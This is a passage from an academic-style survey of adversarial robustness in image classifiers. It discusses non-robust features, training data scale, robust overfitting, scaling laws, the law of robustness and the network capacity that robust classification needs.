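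This narrows the useful-feature explanation but does not refute it. Ilyas and colleagues define usefulness as correlation with the label, and their networks did use these patterns to classify new photographs. But the patterns a network learns depend on its training objective as well as the images, so the dataset alone does not determine how the network will be brittle.

### Brittle fragments of visible patterns

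Patterns that look like noise in a perturbation can come from something people recognise. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) suggest that many non-robust features respond to small parts of larger, robust patterns. For instance, a network might rely on the texture of a dog's nose, where a person sees the whole dog. Springer et al. distinguish these fragments from dataset artefacts unrelated to anything visible.

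Their test combines two of the earlier constructions. They trained networks on relabelled adversarial examples, so that the networks should learn only non-robust features, and tested them on images rebuilt from an adversarially trained network's representation, which should contain only robust ones. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the networks would have learned nothing that helps them classify the test images.

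On CIFAR-10, the network trained with random relabelling scored 21.4% to 23.4% on such images, depending on the budget of the adversarially trained network. Leaked robust features could account for this, so the researchers repeated the test with fixed relabelling, where leakage cannot help. Accuracy was 11.1% to 14.3%, slightly above the 10% expected from guessing, even though robust features should have pulled it below that level. The result was clearer on ImageNet-9, a set of small photographs in nine classes, where the network scored 21.8% to 24.4%, compared with 11.1% from guessing.

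The conclusion requires that the rebuilt images contain no separate brittle patterns, which is doubtful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* reports that networks trained on such images go back to relying on non-robust features. Its explanation, however, is close to that of Springer and colleagues: a robust feature is made up of many brittle ones, so a procedure that preserves the robust feature also preserves its parts.

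Fragments would also help explain why networks only partly agree. A dog has many predictive details, and two networks may learn different ones. Springer and colleagues tested an ordinary network on images rebuilt from another network's representation. Accuracy was 58.3% when the other network was also ordinary. It rose to 79.9% when the other network was adversarially trained with a very small L2 budget of 1/16, and fell to 56.3% with a budget of 1. Slightly robust features were the most shared across networks.

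The same held for attacks. With an L2 limit of 2, targeted perturbations made for an ordinary ResNet50 mostly failed against networks with other architectures, but they succeeded far more often when the source network had slight adversarial training. Nakkiran's ordinary perturbations, with a limit of 2.5, had transferred 82.5% of the time, but those networks all had the same architecture. Some of the patterns that count as shared in an ensemble with one architecture may therefore be specific to that architecture.

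### Clean images on which brittle patterns mislead

A feature that predicts the label on average can still predict the wrong label for a particular image. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for such images among the 50,000 unmodified photographs of the ImageNet validation set. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with one adversarially trained at an L2 budget of 1. Both were right on 66.14% of the images and both were wrong on 19.57%. The ordinary network alone was right on 10.00%, and the adversarially trained network alone on 4.28%, or 2,140 images. Across 17 adversarially trained networks of several designs, the share of images that only the adversarially trained network got right ranged from 3.1% to 5.3%.

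Zhang and colleagues call these images jammed, meaning that brittle patterns stop the ordinary network from classifying them correctly when it otherwise could. Blurring the jammed images raised the ordinary network's accuracy on them from zero to 31.8%. A stronger blur lowered its accuracy from 100% to 23.7% on images that only the ordinary network had classified correctly. Cropping the edges and enlarging the rest also raised accuracy on the first group and lowered it on the second.

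The fine detail alone did not cause the wrong answer. The researchers combined the fine detail of a jammed image with the coarse structure of an image that both networks classify correctly. The ordinary network gave the jammed image's wrong label to only 0.17% of these hybrids. They conclude that the detail causes the error only when it is aligned with the structure of its own image.

Selection could produce much of this. The jammed images are by definition ones that the ordinary network gets wrong, so any alteration can only raise its accuracy on them. Many may be borderline cases, in which the fine detail decides between two likely classes but would have no such effect on an unrelated picture. The group's instability also suggests selection. After the researchers cropped 2% of the image, 738 of the 2,140 jammed images left the group and 873 others entered it. Groups obtained with different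 network designs typically had less than 15% of their combined images in common. Any two imperfect networks will disagree on some pictures, and Zhang and colleagues do not report how often two ordinary ResNet-50s would.

Comparing the two kinds of disagreement avoids part of the problem. If two networks are equally accurate, chance disagreements fall equally on both sides and cancel when one subtracts. The ResNet-50 results then give the net cost of giving up brittle patterns at each budget:

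| L2 budget in adversarial training | Only the ordinary network is right | Only the adversarially trained network is right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.61% | 4.63% | 3.0 points |
| 1 | 10.00% | 4.28% | 5.7 points |
| 3 | 16.93% | 3.61% | 13.3 points |

A useful feature only has to be predictive on average, which means that the correct cases outweigh the wrong ones over the whole distribution. A feature that agrees with the label 95% of the time is misleading on one image in twenty, even without an attacker. Jammed images are therefore compatible with the useful-feature explanation, and some must exist if it is right.

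The differences also suggest that the most fragile patterns contribute the least to accuracy. Training against perturbations of up to 0.5 lowers ImageNet accuracy by about three points, and raising the limit to 3 lowers it by another ten. Lost features explain only part of this drop, since adversarially trained networks also do badly on rare examples.

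## Whether more training data makes models robust

More data may help adversarial training, which penalises brittle patterns, more than ordinary training, which keeps any predictive pattern. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, tried both kinds of training on the same enlarged dataset. They added 500,000 unlabelled images from 80 Million Tiny Images, of which CIFAR-10 is a labelled subset, to CIFAR-10's 50,000 labelled training images. They labelled the new images with a classifier trained on the original ones. They then attacked the trained networks with L∞ perturbations of up to 8/255 and compared them with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises any difference between a model's predictions on an image and on its perturbed version.

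| Training | Images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 550,000 | 96.4% | 0% |
| Adversarial (TRADES) | 50,000 | 84.9% | 55.4% |
| Adversarial (TRADES loss, enlarged set) | 550,000 | 89.7% | 62.5% |

Adversarial training on eleven times as many images raised robust accuracy by 7 points, but ordinary training on the same images produced an excellent classifier with no robustness.

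### Ordinary training on very large datasets

A training set of 550,000 images is small by current standards. CLIP, a model that matches photographs with captions, learned from a far larger one. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) asked whether so much data had changed the geometry that makes attacks possible. They started from random noise and followed the gradient until CLIP's similarity score for "a photo of a cat" reached 0.6, about twice the score of a typical cat photograph. They repeated this from many starting points and estimated the number of directions in which the resulting images varied.

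At CIFAR-10's image size, which has 3,072 colour values, the images that CLIP confidently matched to a description varied in about 2,650 directions. The figure was about 3,060 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 0% robust accuracy, and about 10 for real cat photographs. At CLIP's own resolution of 150,528 values, the images varied in more than 135,000 directions, whether the description was meaningful or a string of random letters. Salvatore and colleagues infer that the images a network confidently accepts as cats fill so much of the space that any other picture lies close to one of them. Across 18 networks, robust accuracy fell as the number of directions rose. The evidence on CLIP is indirect, because the number of directions does not measure the share of photographs that CLIP would misclassify under an attack of a fixed maximum size.

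*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 image models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. On the fitted line, ten times more data lowers the share of successful attacks by 3.2 percentage points. Over the whole range, a factor of about 18,000, the fitted share falls from 36% to 23%. Ten times more parameters lowered the share by 13.4 points. Models with more data also tend to be larger, so part of the apparent benefit of data may come from size. Most CLIP models did worse than the line predicts, which the researchers attribute to the poor quality of web captions and images.

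However, those attacks used masks, pasted objects, corruptions and changes of style, and they neither limited the size of the change nor used the gradient. A model can learn to tolerate some visible changes just by seeing varied photographs, so the slow improvement is weak evidence about tiny worst-case perturbations. The 0% figure from Carmon and colleagues is more relevant to those perturbations.

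### Two concentric spheres

Experiments on photographs leave open whether a still larger sample would help. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, also known as *Adversarial Spheres*, avoided this uncertainty by using a task that can supply unlimited data. The model has to tell whether a point in 500 dimensions lies on a sphere of radius 1 or a concentric sphere of radius 1.3. A boundary halfway between the spheres classifies every point correctly and withstands any L2 perturbation smaller than 0.15.

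They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million different points. It made no errors on 10 million random test points from each sphere. They then ran PGD, moving the point back onto its own sphere after each step so that its true label could not change and it remained a possible input. The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from a random starting point on the inner sphere, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The misclassified points belonged to the data distribution but were so rare that random sampling missed them.

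A simpler network shows how this can happen. Its decision depends on a weighted sum of squares,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{500}\alpha_i z_i^2,$$

where the zᵢ are the input's coordinates after a rotation and the αᵢ are learned. The network answers "inner" when the sum is below 1. On the inner sphere the squares add up to 1, so the sum is an average of the αᵢ, and on the outer sphere it is 1.69 times such an average. The network is right everywhere only if every αᵢ lies between 0.59 and 1. A random point spreads its length over all 500 axes, so coefficients that are too large and too small cancel. An attacker moves the point towards the axes with the wrong coefficients. The one-example classifier in the Gaussian task failed for the same reason.

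When Gilmer and colleagues trained this network on the unlimited stream of points, every coefficient ended up in the correct range. With a training set of one million points, most coefficients were outside it, although the network again made no errors on 20 million random test points. Here a shortage of data did cause the brittleness, even though one million points were ample for standard accuracy. But the two-layer network remained brittle after training on the same unlimited stream, so how much data is enough depends on the model. The training objective matters too. When the researchers started the simple network from a perfect solution, further training reduced its average loss but introduced adversarial errors.

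They also proved that, on this task, no model can be both slightly inaccurate and robust. If a model misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance d from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

$$d\;\approx\;\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where n is the dimension and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. In high dimensions, nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to any given equator. Even if all the errors sit in one compact cap around a pole, the cap must reach almost to the equator to cover 1% of the surface. For n = 500, an error rate of 1% gives a distance of 0.10, and one in ten million gives 0.23. Doubling the distance again would take an error rate of about one in 10²⁵. On such a task, more data improves robustness only by reducing ordinary errors, and the return is tiny.

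The difficulty depends on the method. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a classifier that links points if the distance between them is below a threshold. Two random points are almost always about 1.41 apart on the inner sphere and about 1.84 apart on the outer sphere, so the classifier needs only a modest sample to separate the spheres, reportedly with almost no errors under attack.

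More training data can make a model less robust if the model fits noisy data exactly. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) studies methods that predict a number instead of a class. When the training set in one simulation grew from 80 to 300 examples, the error under a perturbation of size 0.1 rose from 1.233 to 2.246 for a method that passes through every training point. The error fell from 0.191 to 0.121 for a method that does not. This agrees with a theorem by Sanyal and colleagues, in which a larger training set places a wrong label near more of the inputs.

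### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that overfitting during adversarial training reduces robust accuracy on test images. On CIFAR-10, with an L∞ budget of 8/255, this accuracy reached 56.8% soon after the researchers first lowered the learning rate, at epoch 100. It then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while the robust loss on the training images kept falling. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, robust test accuracy fell from 37.3% to 14.5%. The researchers call this robust overfitting.

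Early stopping made plain PGD training as robust as TRADES, which had seemed a clear improvement over it. Rice and colleagues showed that the published score for TRADES also came from an early checkpoint. Changing the size of the network did not prevent the later decline in robustness, and of the other remedies tested, including penalties and data augmentation, only additional unlabelled data did better than early stopping. The peak figures are slightly too high, because the researchers chose the best checkpoint by its score on the test set.

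The late decline resembles the behaviour of Nakkiran's squares network and suggests that an adversarially trained network eventually learns sampling artefacts from natural photographs. These artefacts cannot explain all of its errors, since the CIFAR-10 network misclassified 43% of attacked images even at its peak.

### Unlabelled and generated images

Schmidt and colleagues trained networks on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and found that reaching a given level of robust accuracy took many more images than reaching the same level of standard accuracy. To test whether the additional images need labels, Carmon and colleagues replaced the labels on 531,000 extra SVHN images with a classifier's guesses. Robust accuracy rose by 4 to 10 points over training on the 73,000 labelled images alone, and restoring the true labels added at most one more point.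 *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports that unlabelled images provide over 95% of the improvement gained from the same number of labelled ones. Both results fit the argument of Zhai and colleagues that unlabelled inputs are enough to make predictions stable.

Later work replaced collected images with artificial ones. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) generated images with a diffusion model, which makes pictures by removing noise step by step. They trained WideResNet-28-10, a medium-sized network, on mixtures of real and generated images, keeping the number of training steps the same. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack at 8/255, both at the best checkpoint and at the end of training.

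| Generated images | Standard accuracy, best checkpoint | Robust accuracy, best checkpoint | Robust accuracy, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.55% | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 100,000 | 88.20% | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 500,000 | 90.76% | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 91.13% | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 50 million | 91.24% | 64.53% | 64.51% |

Robust overfitting disappeared at about 500,000 generated images, and using a hundred times as many added less than two points. Wang and colleagues attribute this levelling-off to the network's limited capacity. A larger network, WideResNet-70-16, continued to improve, from 65.54% with one million images to 70.69% with 50 million. However, it trained for five times as many epochs with the larger set, so the extra images may not explain all of the improvement.

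The quality of the generated images mattered as much as their number. The previous record for robust accuracy without outside data, 66.11%, was set with 100 million images from an older diffusion model. Wang and colleagues beat it by more than four percentage points with half as many images. They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when they are more alike. With one million images, reducing the FID from 35.54 to 1.82 raised the smaller network's robust accuracy from 57.78% to 63.35%.

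The CIFAR-10 diffusion model was trained only on the 50,000 photographs in the CIFAR-10 training set, so the images it generated contain no new observations of the world. Training on those images still gave ten more points of robust accuracy. Some of the apparent shortage of data must therefore come from how adversarial training uses its examples.

Web-scale data has also helped adversarial training of image-text models. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a model adversarially on such data from the start, and its robustness on ImageNet exceeded that of the best earlier models of its kind by about 20%. Earlier defences only adjusted an existing CLIP model, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the data from that of much longer adversarial training.

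### A scaling law and its ceiling

If robust accuracy keeps rising with data, one can ask where it would stop. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained eight sizes of WideResNet, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million generated CIFAR-10 images. They fitted the test loss with a formula that is equivalent to

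$$L(N,D,F)\;=\;\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}\;+\;\frac{B\,(1+F)^{\zeta}}{D^{\beta}}\;+\;E\,(1+F)^{\eta}$$

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of images and F their FID, and the other symbols are fitted constants. The left-hand term shrinks as the network grows and the middle term as the dataset grows. The last term remains however large both become, and only better images reduce it. With perfect images, F is zero and the remaining loss is E, which they estimate at 0.48.

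The law also gives the best way to divide a fixed amount of computation between network size and dataset size. With high-quality images, the two should grow at nearly the same rate, so a network trained with a hundred times more computation should have about nine times more parameters and see eleven times more images. Earlier record-holders had used networks that were too large for their datasets. Following the law, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million parameters that beat a previous record-holder with 267 million. Their largest network reached 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% standard accuracy.

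The law predicts that accuracy, converted from loss, will plateau near 90% at the usual perturbation budget of 8/255. Reaching that plateau would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, about a billion times as many as the study's best network used. Extrapolating that far is unreliable. A second version of the formula gave a limiting loss of 0.52 instead of 0.48, and the loss mixes performance on ordinary and perturbed images. The exact height of the plateau is therefore less certain than the claim that scaling alone is impractical.

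Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that the plateau exists because some attacked images no longer show their original class. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 classified the 2,629 test images on which the best network had failed under AutoAttack. The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, the perturbation had created a recognisable object of another class, and most of the people made the same mistake as the network. The other invalid images had become too ambiguous to classify.

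On average, the people gave the original label to about 64% of the 2,629 images. If they also labeled every image that the network classified correctly without error, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted plateau. The match may be partly luck, because the extrapolation was large and the panel consisted of three colleagues. The 90% figure also doesn't measure how well people resist attack, because the perturbations targeted the network, and perturbations designed to fool people might fool them more often.

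The network failed on 26.3% of the attacked test set. Invalid images account for 7.3 points of this, and the other 19.0 points are mistakes on pictures that people can still recognise. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy would rise to 79.49%.

### Current records

RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, ranks defended models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a July 2026 survey of the leaderboard's entries, lists a WideResNet-94-16 as the most robust CIFAR-10 model at an L∞ budget of 8/255, with a robust accuracy of 75.28%. Its standard accuracy, measured on unmodified images, is 93.6%, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifiers. Bartoldson and colleagues had reached a robust accuracy of 73.71% two years earlier with the same network design, so progress has been slow.

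On ImageNet, with half that budget, the 30 listed models average 46.69% robust accuracy. A figure caption in *VanillaBench* gives a maximum of 64%, but the captions also give 64% for CIFAR-10, which contradicts the text, so the ImageNet maximum is uncertain. The ten most robust ImageNet models average 77.94% standard accuracy, compared with 91.0% for the best ordinary model.

### When more data lowers accuracy

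Some theorems imply that adversarial training can get worse with more data. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (Min, Chen and Karbasi, 2020) gives an example with points in a plane. At each of N horizontal positions, the point of class +1 lies a small distance μ above the horizontal axis, and the point of class −1 lies μ below it. The learner chooses a boundary whose height can differ from position to position, and keeps it as close to the axis as the training points allow. Without any data, the learner picks the axis, which separates the classes perfectly.

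If the perturbation budget ε is more than twice μ and the training set contains a +1 point, the learner has to lower the boundary there to a depth of ε − μ to keep every perturbed version of that point on the correct side. This puts the unseen −1 point at that position on the wrong side. As the training set covers more positions, standard accuracy falls from 100% to 50% while robust accuracy rises from 0% to 50%. No classifier could achieve higher robust accuracy, because the attacker can move both points at a position to the same place.

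Min and colleagues measure generalisation on unperturbed test data, so their result does not show that more data makes models less robust. They prove similar results for Gaussian data. If the attacker's budget is small compared with the mean of every feature, more data always lowers the loss on unperturbed inputs. If the budget is at least as large as every mean, more data raises that loss once the training set is big enough, because the learner then has enough evidence that an attacker can reverse every feature and stops using them. With one feature of mean 1, a noise level of 2 and a budget of 1.2, the learner uses the feature correctly 42% of the time after four examples, but only 2% of the time after 400. For budgets just below the mean, Min and colleagues report that the loss falls, rises and falls again as data is added, although applying their definition of the learner to a single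 feature gives a steady fall.

Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, prove the related result that more data can widen the gap between adversarially trained and ordinary models in error on unperturbed inputs. CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255 does not appear to be in the range where more data hurts, since extra images raised both standard and robust accuracy in experiments by Carmon and colleagues and in experiments with diffusion models. A larger budget could change this, because fewer features would remain predictive under the perturbations it allows.

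### How much of the gap comes from a shortage of data

The experiments with WideResNet-28-10 give a rough estimate of how much extra data helps adversarial training. Without generated images, the gap between standard and robust accuracy was 30 points at the best checkpoint and 37 at the end of training. With 50 million generated images, it was 27 points at both. The extra data therefore narrowed the gap by about ten points for a network trained to the end, but by only about three for one stopped early. At the best checkpoint, robust accuracy rose by ten points, but the gap narrowed less because standard accuracy also rose by almost seven.

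The 27 points that remained are harder to explain. Larger networks, better images and longer training have since reduced the gap to about 18 points in the leading CIFAR-10 model. Invalid images may account for up to seven of those 18 points, if their share is similar to the one Bartoldson and colleagues found. The rest could come from too few parameters, imperfect training, or the unavoidable loss of useful non-robust features during adversarial training. A curve that levels off as data grows is consistent with all of these. The scaling law has separate terms for parameters and images, but the network and the dataset must grow together to approach its ceiling.

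Under ordinary training, the size of the training set explains none of the gap in these results, at least up to 550,000 CIFAR-10 images, though it could matter at far larger sizes. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) describe a task in which a robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, but the amount of data needed to learn the robust one grows exponentially. In their experiments on datasets such as CIFAR-10, the amount of training data was the main factor in robust performance. They also found that ordinary classifiers benefit from directions in which the images vary little, while robust classifiers cannot use them. The sampling and useful-feature explanations can therefore both apply to the same images. If the exponential requirement also holds for natural images, more data would in principle make networks robust, but no one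 could collect enough.

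## How many parameters a robust fit needs

A larger training set gives a model more to fit. In Nakkiran's task with black and white squares, the network that memorised wrong labels had to change its output over a very short distance. A network with more parameters might fit the same labels with an output that changes more gradually. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) estimates how many parameters that takes.

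### The law of robustness

They measure steepness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in a model's output and the change in input that produced it:

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\;=\;\sup_{x\ne x'}\frac{|f(x)-f(x')|}{\lVert x-x'\rVert_2}$$

A small Lipschitz constant Lip(f) guarantees robustness. If a model f gives an image a score of +1 and classifies it by the sign of the score, an attacker must move the image by an L2 distance of at least 1/Lip(f) to change the classification.

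The law concerns a model with p parameters and n training points in d dimensions, with labels between −1 and +1. The labels contain noise with variance σ², which nobody could predict from the inputs. Suppose the model's mean squared error on the training set is lower than σ² by some amount κ. The model must then have fitted part of the noise, and with high probability

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\;\gtrsim\;\frac{\kappa}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

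apart from constants and logarithmic factors. More data or more dimensions raise this floor, and more parameters lower it.

To see why, take a single function with Lipschitz constant L, chosen before anyone draws the data, and let the labels be coin flips. In high dimensions, a function with a small L has almost the same value nearly everywhere, a property known as isoperimetry. It therefore cannot be near +1 on half the points and near −1 on the other half. The chance that it fits all n labels is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can compute roughly e^p noticeably different functions, so the chance that any of them fits is at most about

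$$e^{\,p}\cdot e^{-nd/L^2}$$

This is negligible unless L² is at least about nd/p.

The proof assumes that the inputs come from a distribution that satisfies isoperimetry, such as a Gaussian or a uniform distribution on a sphere, or from a mixture of a limited number of such distributions. It also assumes that the parameters are not extremely large and that a small change in them changes the function only slightly. Finally, it assumes that the labels are noisy, because without noise some small model might be smooth and correct everywhere.

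Bubeck and Sellke also show that the law is nearly the best possible. A model can store every training point and put a smooth bump of the right sign around each one. Such a model has n(d + 1) parameters, and its Lipschitz constant stays bounded however large n and d become.

### What the law implies for CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 colour values each, and a ResNet18 has about 11 million parameters. Without the factor κ/σ and the constants, the floor is

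$$\sqrt{\frac{50{,}000\times 3{,}072}{11{,}000{,}000}}\;\approx\;3.7$$

The law scales the inputs so that a typical one has length 1 and two random ones are about 1.41 apart. A Lipschitz constant of 3.7 guarantees safety only against perturbations smaller than 1/3.7 ≈ 0.27, about a fifth of that distance.

| Training points | Dimensions | Parameters | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 3,072 | 11 million | 3.7 |
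| 50,000 | 3,072 | 154 million | 1.0 |
| 550,000 | 3,072 | 11 million | 12.4 |
| 550,000 | 3,072 | 121 million | 3.7 |
| 50,000 | 100 | 11 million | 0.7 |

The omitted factor κ/σ makes the floor depend on how many labels are wrong. When a model fits every label exactly, κ equals σ² and the factor is σ. If 10% of the labels are wrong at random, σ is 0.6 and the floor falls from 3.7 to 2.2. If 1% are wrong, σ is 0.2 and the floor is 0.7. With no label noise, the law gives no floor.

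The law states a necessary but not sufficient condition for a smooth fit. With 154 million parameters a smooth fit may exist, but training won't necessarily find it. Even a smooth fit can be useless on new inputs. On evenly spread data, the bumps around the training points don't reach new inputs, so the model outputs zero there. Conversely, a model with a high Lipschitz constant may still be robust around most images, because the constant measures only the steepest slope anywhere. Bubeck and Sellke call the relation between training error, the Lipschitz constant and robust test error an open problem.

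The third row of the table shows that adding data can help robustness in one way and hinder it in another. In Schmidt's Gaussian task, more examples make a classifier robust because their errors average out. Under the law of robustness, however, eleven times as many examples require eleven times as many parameters to keep the floor at 3.7. A developer who collects more images to remove sampling artefacts may therefore also need a larger network. Training a large network and compressing it into a small one does little to avoid this, because Bubeck and Sellke prove that it improves the trade-off between size and robustness by at most a logarithmic factor.

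A network needs more parameters only if it keeps fitting the noise. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a developer could stop training once the error reaches the noise level, and they take the success of early stopping in Rice and colleagues' experiments as confirmation. Wang, Pang and colleagues improved a network of fixed size by training it on more generated images, which is compatible with the law if the network no longer memorised individual labels.

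How much the law constrains real networks depends mostly on d. Photographs do not vary freely in all 3,072 colour values, and Bubeck and Sellke hope that the law holds with d replaced by an effective dimension, roughly the number of directions in which the images vary. They cite estimates of slightly more than 10 for MNIST and about 40 for ImageNet. They warn that data confined to a small region behave as if they had more dimensions, so these estimates may be too low for this purpose. If the effective dimension of CIFAR-10 were 100, the floor for a ResNet18 would be 0.7, which is too low to matter.

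The minimum number of parameters also depends on isoperimetry. According to *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022), a smooth fit on general distributions may need only a number of parameters proportional to n, rather than nd. *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists later extensions, including one to common classification losses and a bound for general bounded distributions that grows as n^(1/d). For CIFAR-10, n^(1/d) is about 1.004, so the bound barely grows with the size of the dataset.

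### Capacity experiments

The main experiments on network size predate the law. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) began with a tiny MNIST network, with two filters in its first layer, four in its second and 64 hidden units, and repeatedly doubled its size. They trained each version separately on unmodified images, one-step perturbations and PGD perturbations, with an L∞ budget of 0.3 for the perturbations. For CIFAR-10, they compared a standard ResNet with one ten times wider, at a budget of 8/255.

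Small networks trained against PGD gave the same answer for every image, although ordinary training made them accurate. A constant answer is right on only about a tenth of the digits, but no attack can change it. Adversarial training succeeded as the networks grew, and the loss on perturbed examples kept falling. Extra size also helped ordinarily trained networks a little against one-step perturbations, mainly when the perturbations were small.

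Mądry and colleagues explain the need for capacity geometrically. A straight line may separate two sets of points, but a robust boundary must also stay outside a box of radius ε around each point, which can force it to bend many times. Their large MNIST network reached 98.8% standard accuracy and 89.3% robust accuracy, but capacity did not solve the whole problem, as their CIFAR-10 network reached only 87.3% and 45.8%.

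Bubeck and Sellke compared these MNIST results with their law. Robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. For 60,000 images and an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law predicts that a robust fit needs roughly 1 to 10 million parameters. The jump came below that range, but the law's estimate was still closer than the old rule of thumb of one parameter per training point. They call the comparison highly speculative, partly because the law concerns L2 distance and the experiments used L∞.

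They apply the same reasoning to ImageNet and estimate that a robust network needs 10 to 100 billion parameters. Networks trained for robustness at the time had 0.1 to 1 billion, so they suggest that robust ImageNet models may not exist yet because networks are too small. This estimate assumes an effective dimension in the thousands. With the published figure of 40, fitting 14 million images robustly would take only 560 million parameters, which is within the range of those networks.

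In other experiments, size also helped with adversarial training, but the results for ordinary training were mixed. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) tested ImageNet networks from half to twice the normal size. With adversarial training, robustness rose with size across this range, with some exceptions under multi-step attacks. Without it, a middle size was the most robust, possibly because larger networks overfitted. *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) examined networks that label every pixel of a street scene. Attacks harmed a 1.5-megabyte network about as much as a 513-megabyte one, but the two also differed in design.

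Some of the apparent benefit of size may come from gradient masking. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) reports that wider networks resisted gradient-based attacks better because their gradients were smaller, and that the advantage disappeared under an alternative attack based on optimisation. This concern applies less to adversarially trained networks. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network classified 46.8% of images correctly under a version of that attack, about the same as under PGD.

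### Why robust classifiers may have to be more complex

The experiments do not explain why a robust classifier would need more capacity. In *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed tasks in which a simple classifier is accurate and a robust one exists, but no simple classifier is robust. One of them closely resembles the second task of Schmidt and colleagues. Each coordinate of the input is +1 or −1 and agrees with the label 51% of the time. A linear classifier that adds up 40,000 coordinates is right 99.997% of the time, but an attacker who can change each coordinate by 0.5 defeats it. As in the task of Schmidt and colleagues, rounding each coordinate to +1 or −1 before adding them up removes the weakness.

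Without rounding, a linear classifier that uses only one coordinate resists the attack, but it is right only 51% of the time. Linear classifiers therefore face a trade-off between standard and robust accuracy on this task, although a nonlinear classifier can achieve both. In the task of Tsipras and colleagues, by contrast, no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust.

Rounding adds little complexity, so Nakkiran built a second task in which the extra complexity is enormous. The input contains a string of bits and one additional number. The label is a very complicated function of the bits, but a small signal in the additional number also reveals it. An ordinary classifier uses that number and is always right. An attacker can erase the signal, so a robust classifier has to compute the complicated function, which takes exponentially long. This task has both a useful non-robust feature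 and a robust one that is too hard for small models, so the useful-feature and capacity explanations are both correct here. Nakkiran concedes that such an extreme function is unlikely in nature and suggests that one too hard for networks of a particular size would be more realistic.

A later experiment partly supports his hypothesis. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) varied how strongly image networks favour simple functions. More complex functions were clearly more robust to four gradient-based attacks, but simpler ones could do better against an attack that uses only the model's output scores. Gradient masking may therefore again explain part of the gain.

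Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) show in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* that if the two classes are well separated, a network with on the order of nd parameters, where d is the input dimension, can classify all n training points correctly under attack. This agrees with the law of robustness. Robustness on new inputs may require the number of parameters to grow exponentially with d, even if a linear classifier makes no errors on unperturbed data.

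In their construction, the points form a regular grid in all coordinates but one. The last coordinate is slightly above or below 1/2, depending on the point's label. A linear classifier can separate the labels using that coordinate alone, but a tiny perturbation can erase the difference, and a robust classifier must therefore encode the label of every grid point. With two positions per coordinate and 101 dimensions, the grid has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, points. The labels can follow any pattern, and a family of networks with too few parameters cannot fit every pattern. If the data vary in only k directions, the number of parameters required is exponential in k instead of the full dimension d, which is a far smaller requirement for a dataset like MNIST.

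Li and colleagues conjecture that robust test accuracy stays low because networks have limited expressive power, not because training algorithms are poor. They note that adversarial training can reach nearly 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images, so the difficulty is in generalising. But their theorem concerns the worst possible labels, and real photographs follow patterns that a network can exploit. Training on generated images also improves robust accuracy without enlarging the network, which is evidence that limited expressive power is not the whole explanation.

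### Training that passes over a robust network

Even with enough data and parameters, training may produce a brittle network although a robust one of the same size fits the data equally well. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, illustrate this with d training examples in d dimensions, split equally between two classes. Example i is √d in coordinate i and zero elsewhere. They compare two networks with one hidden unit per example. Each unit computes a weighted sum plus a constant, the bias, and outputs the result, or zero if the result is negative.

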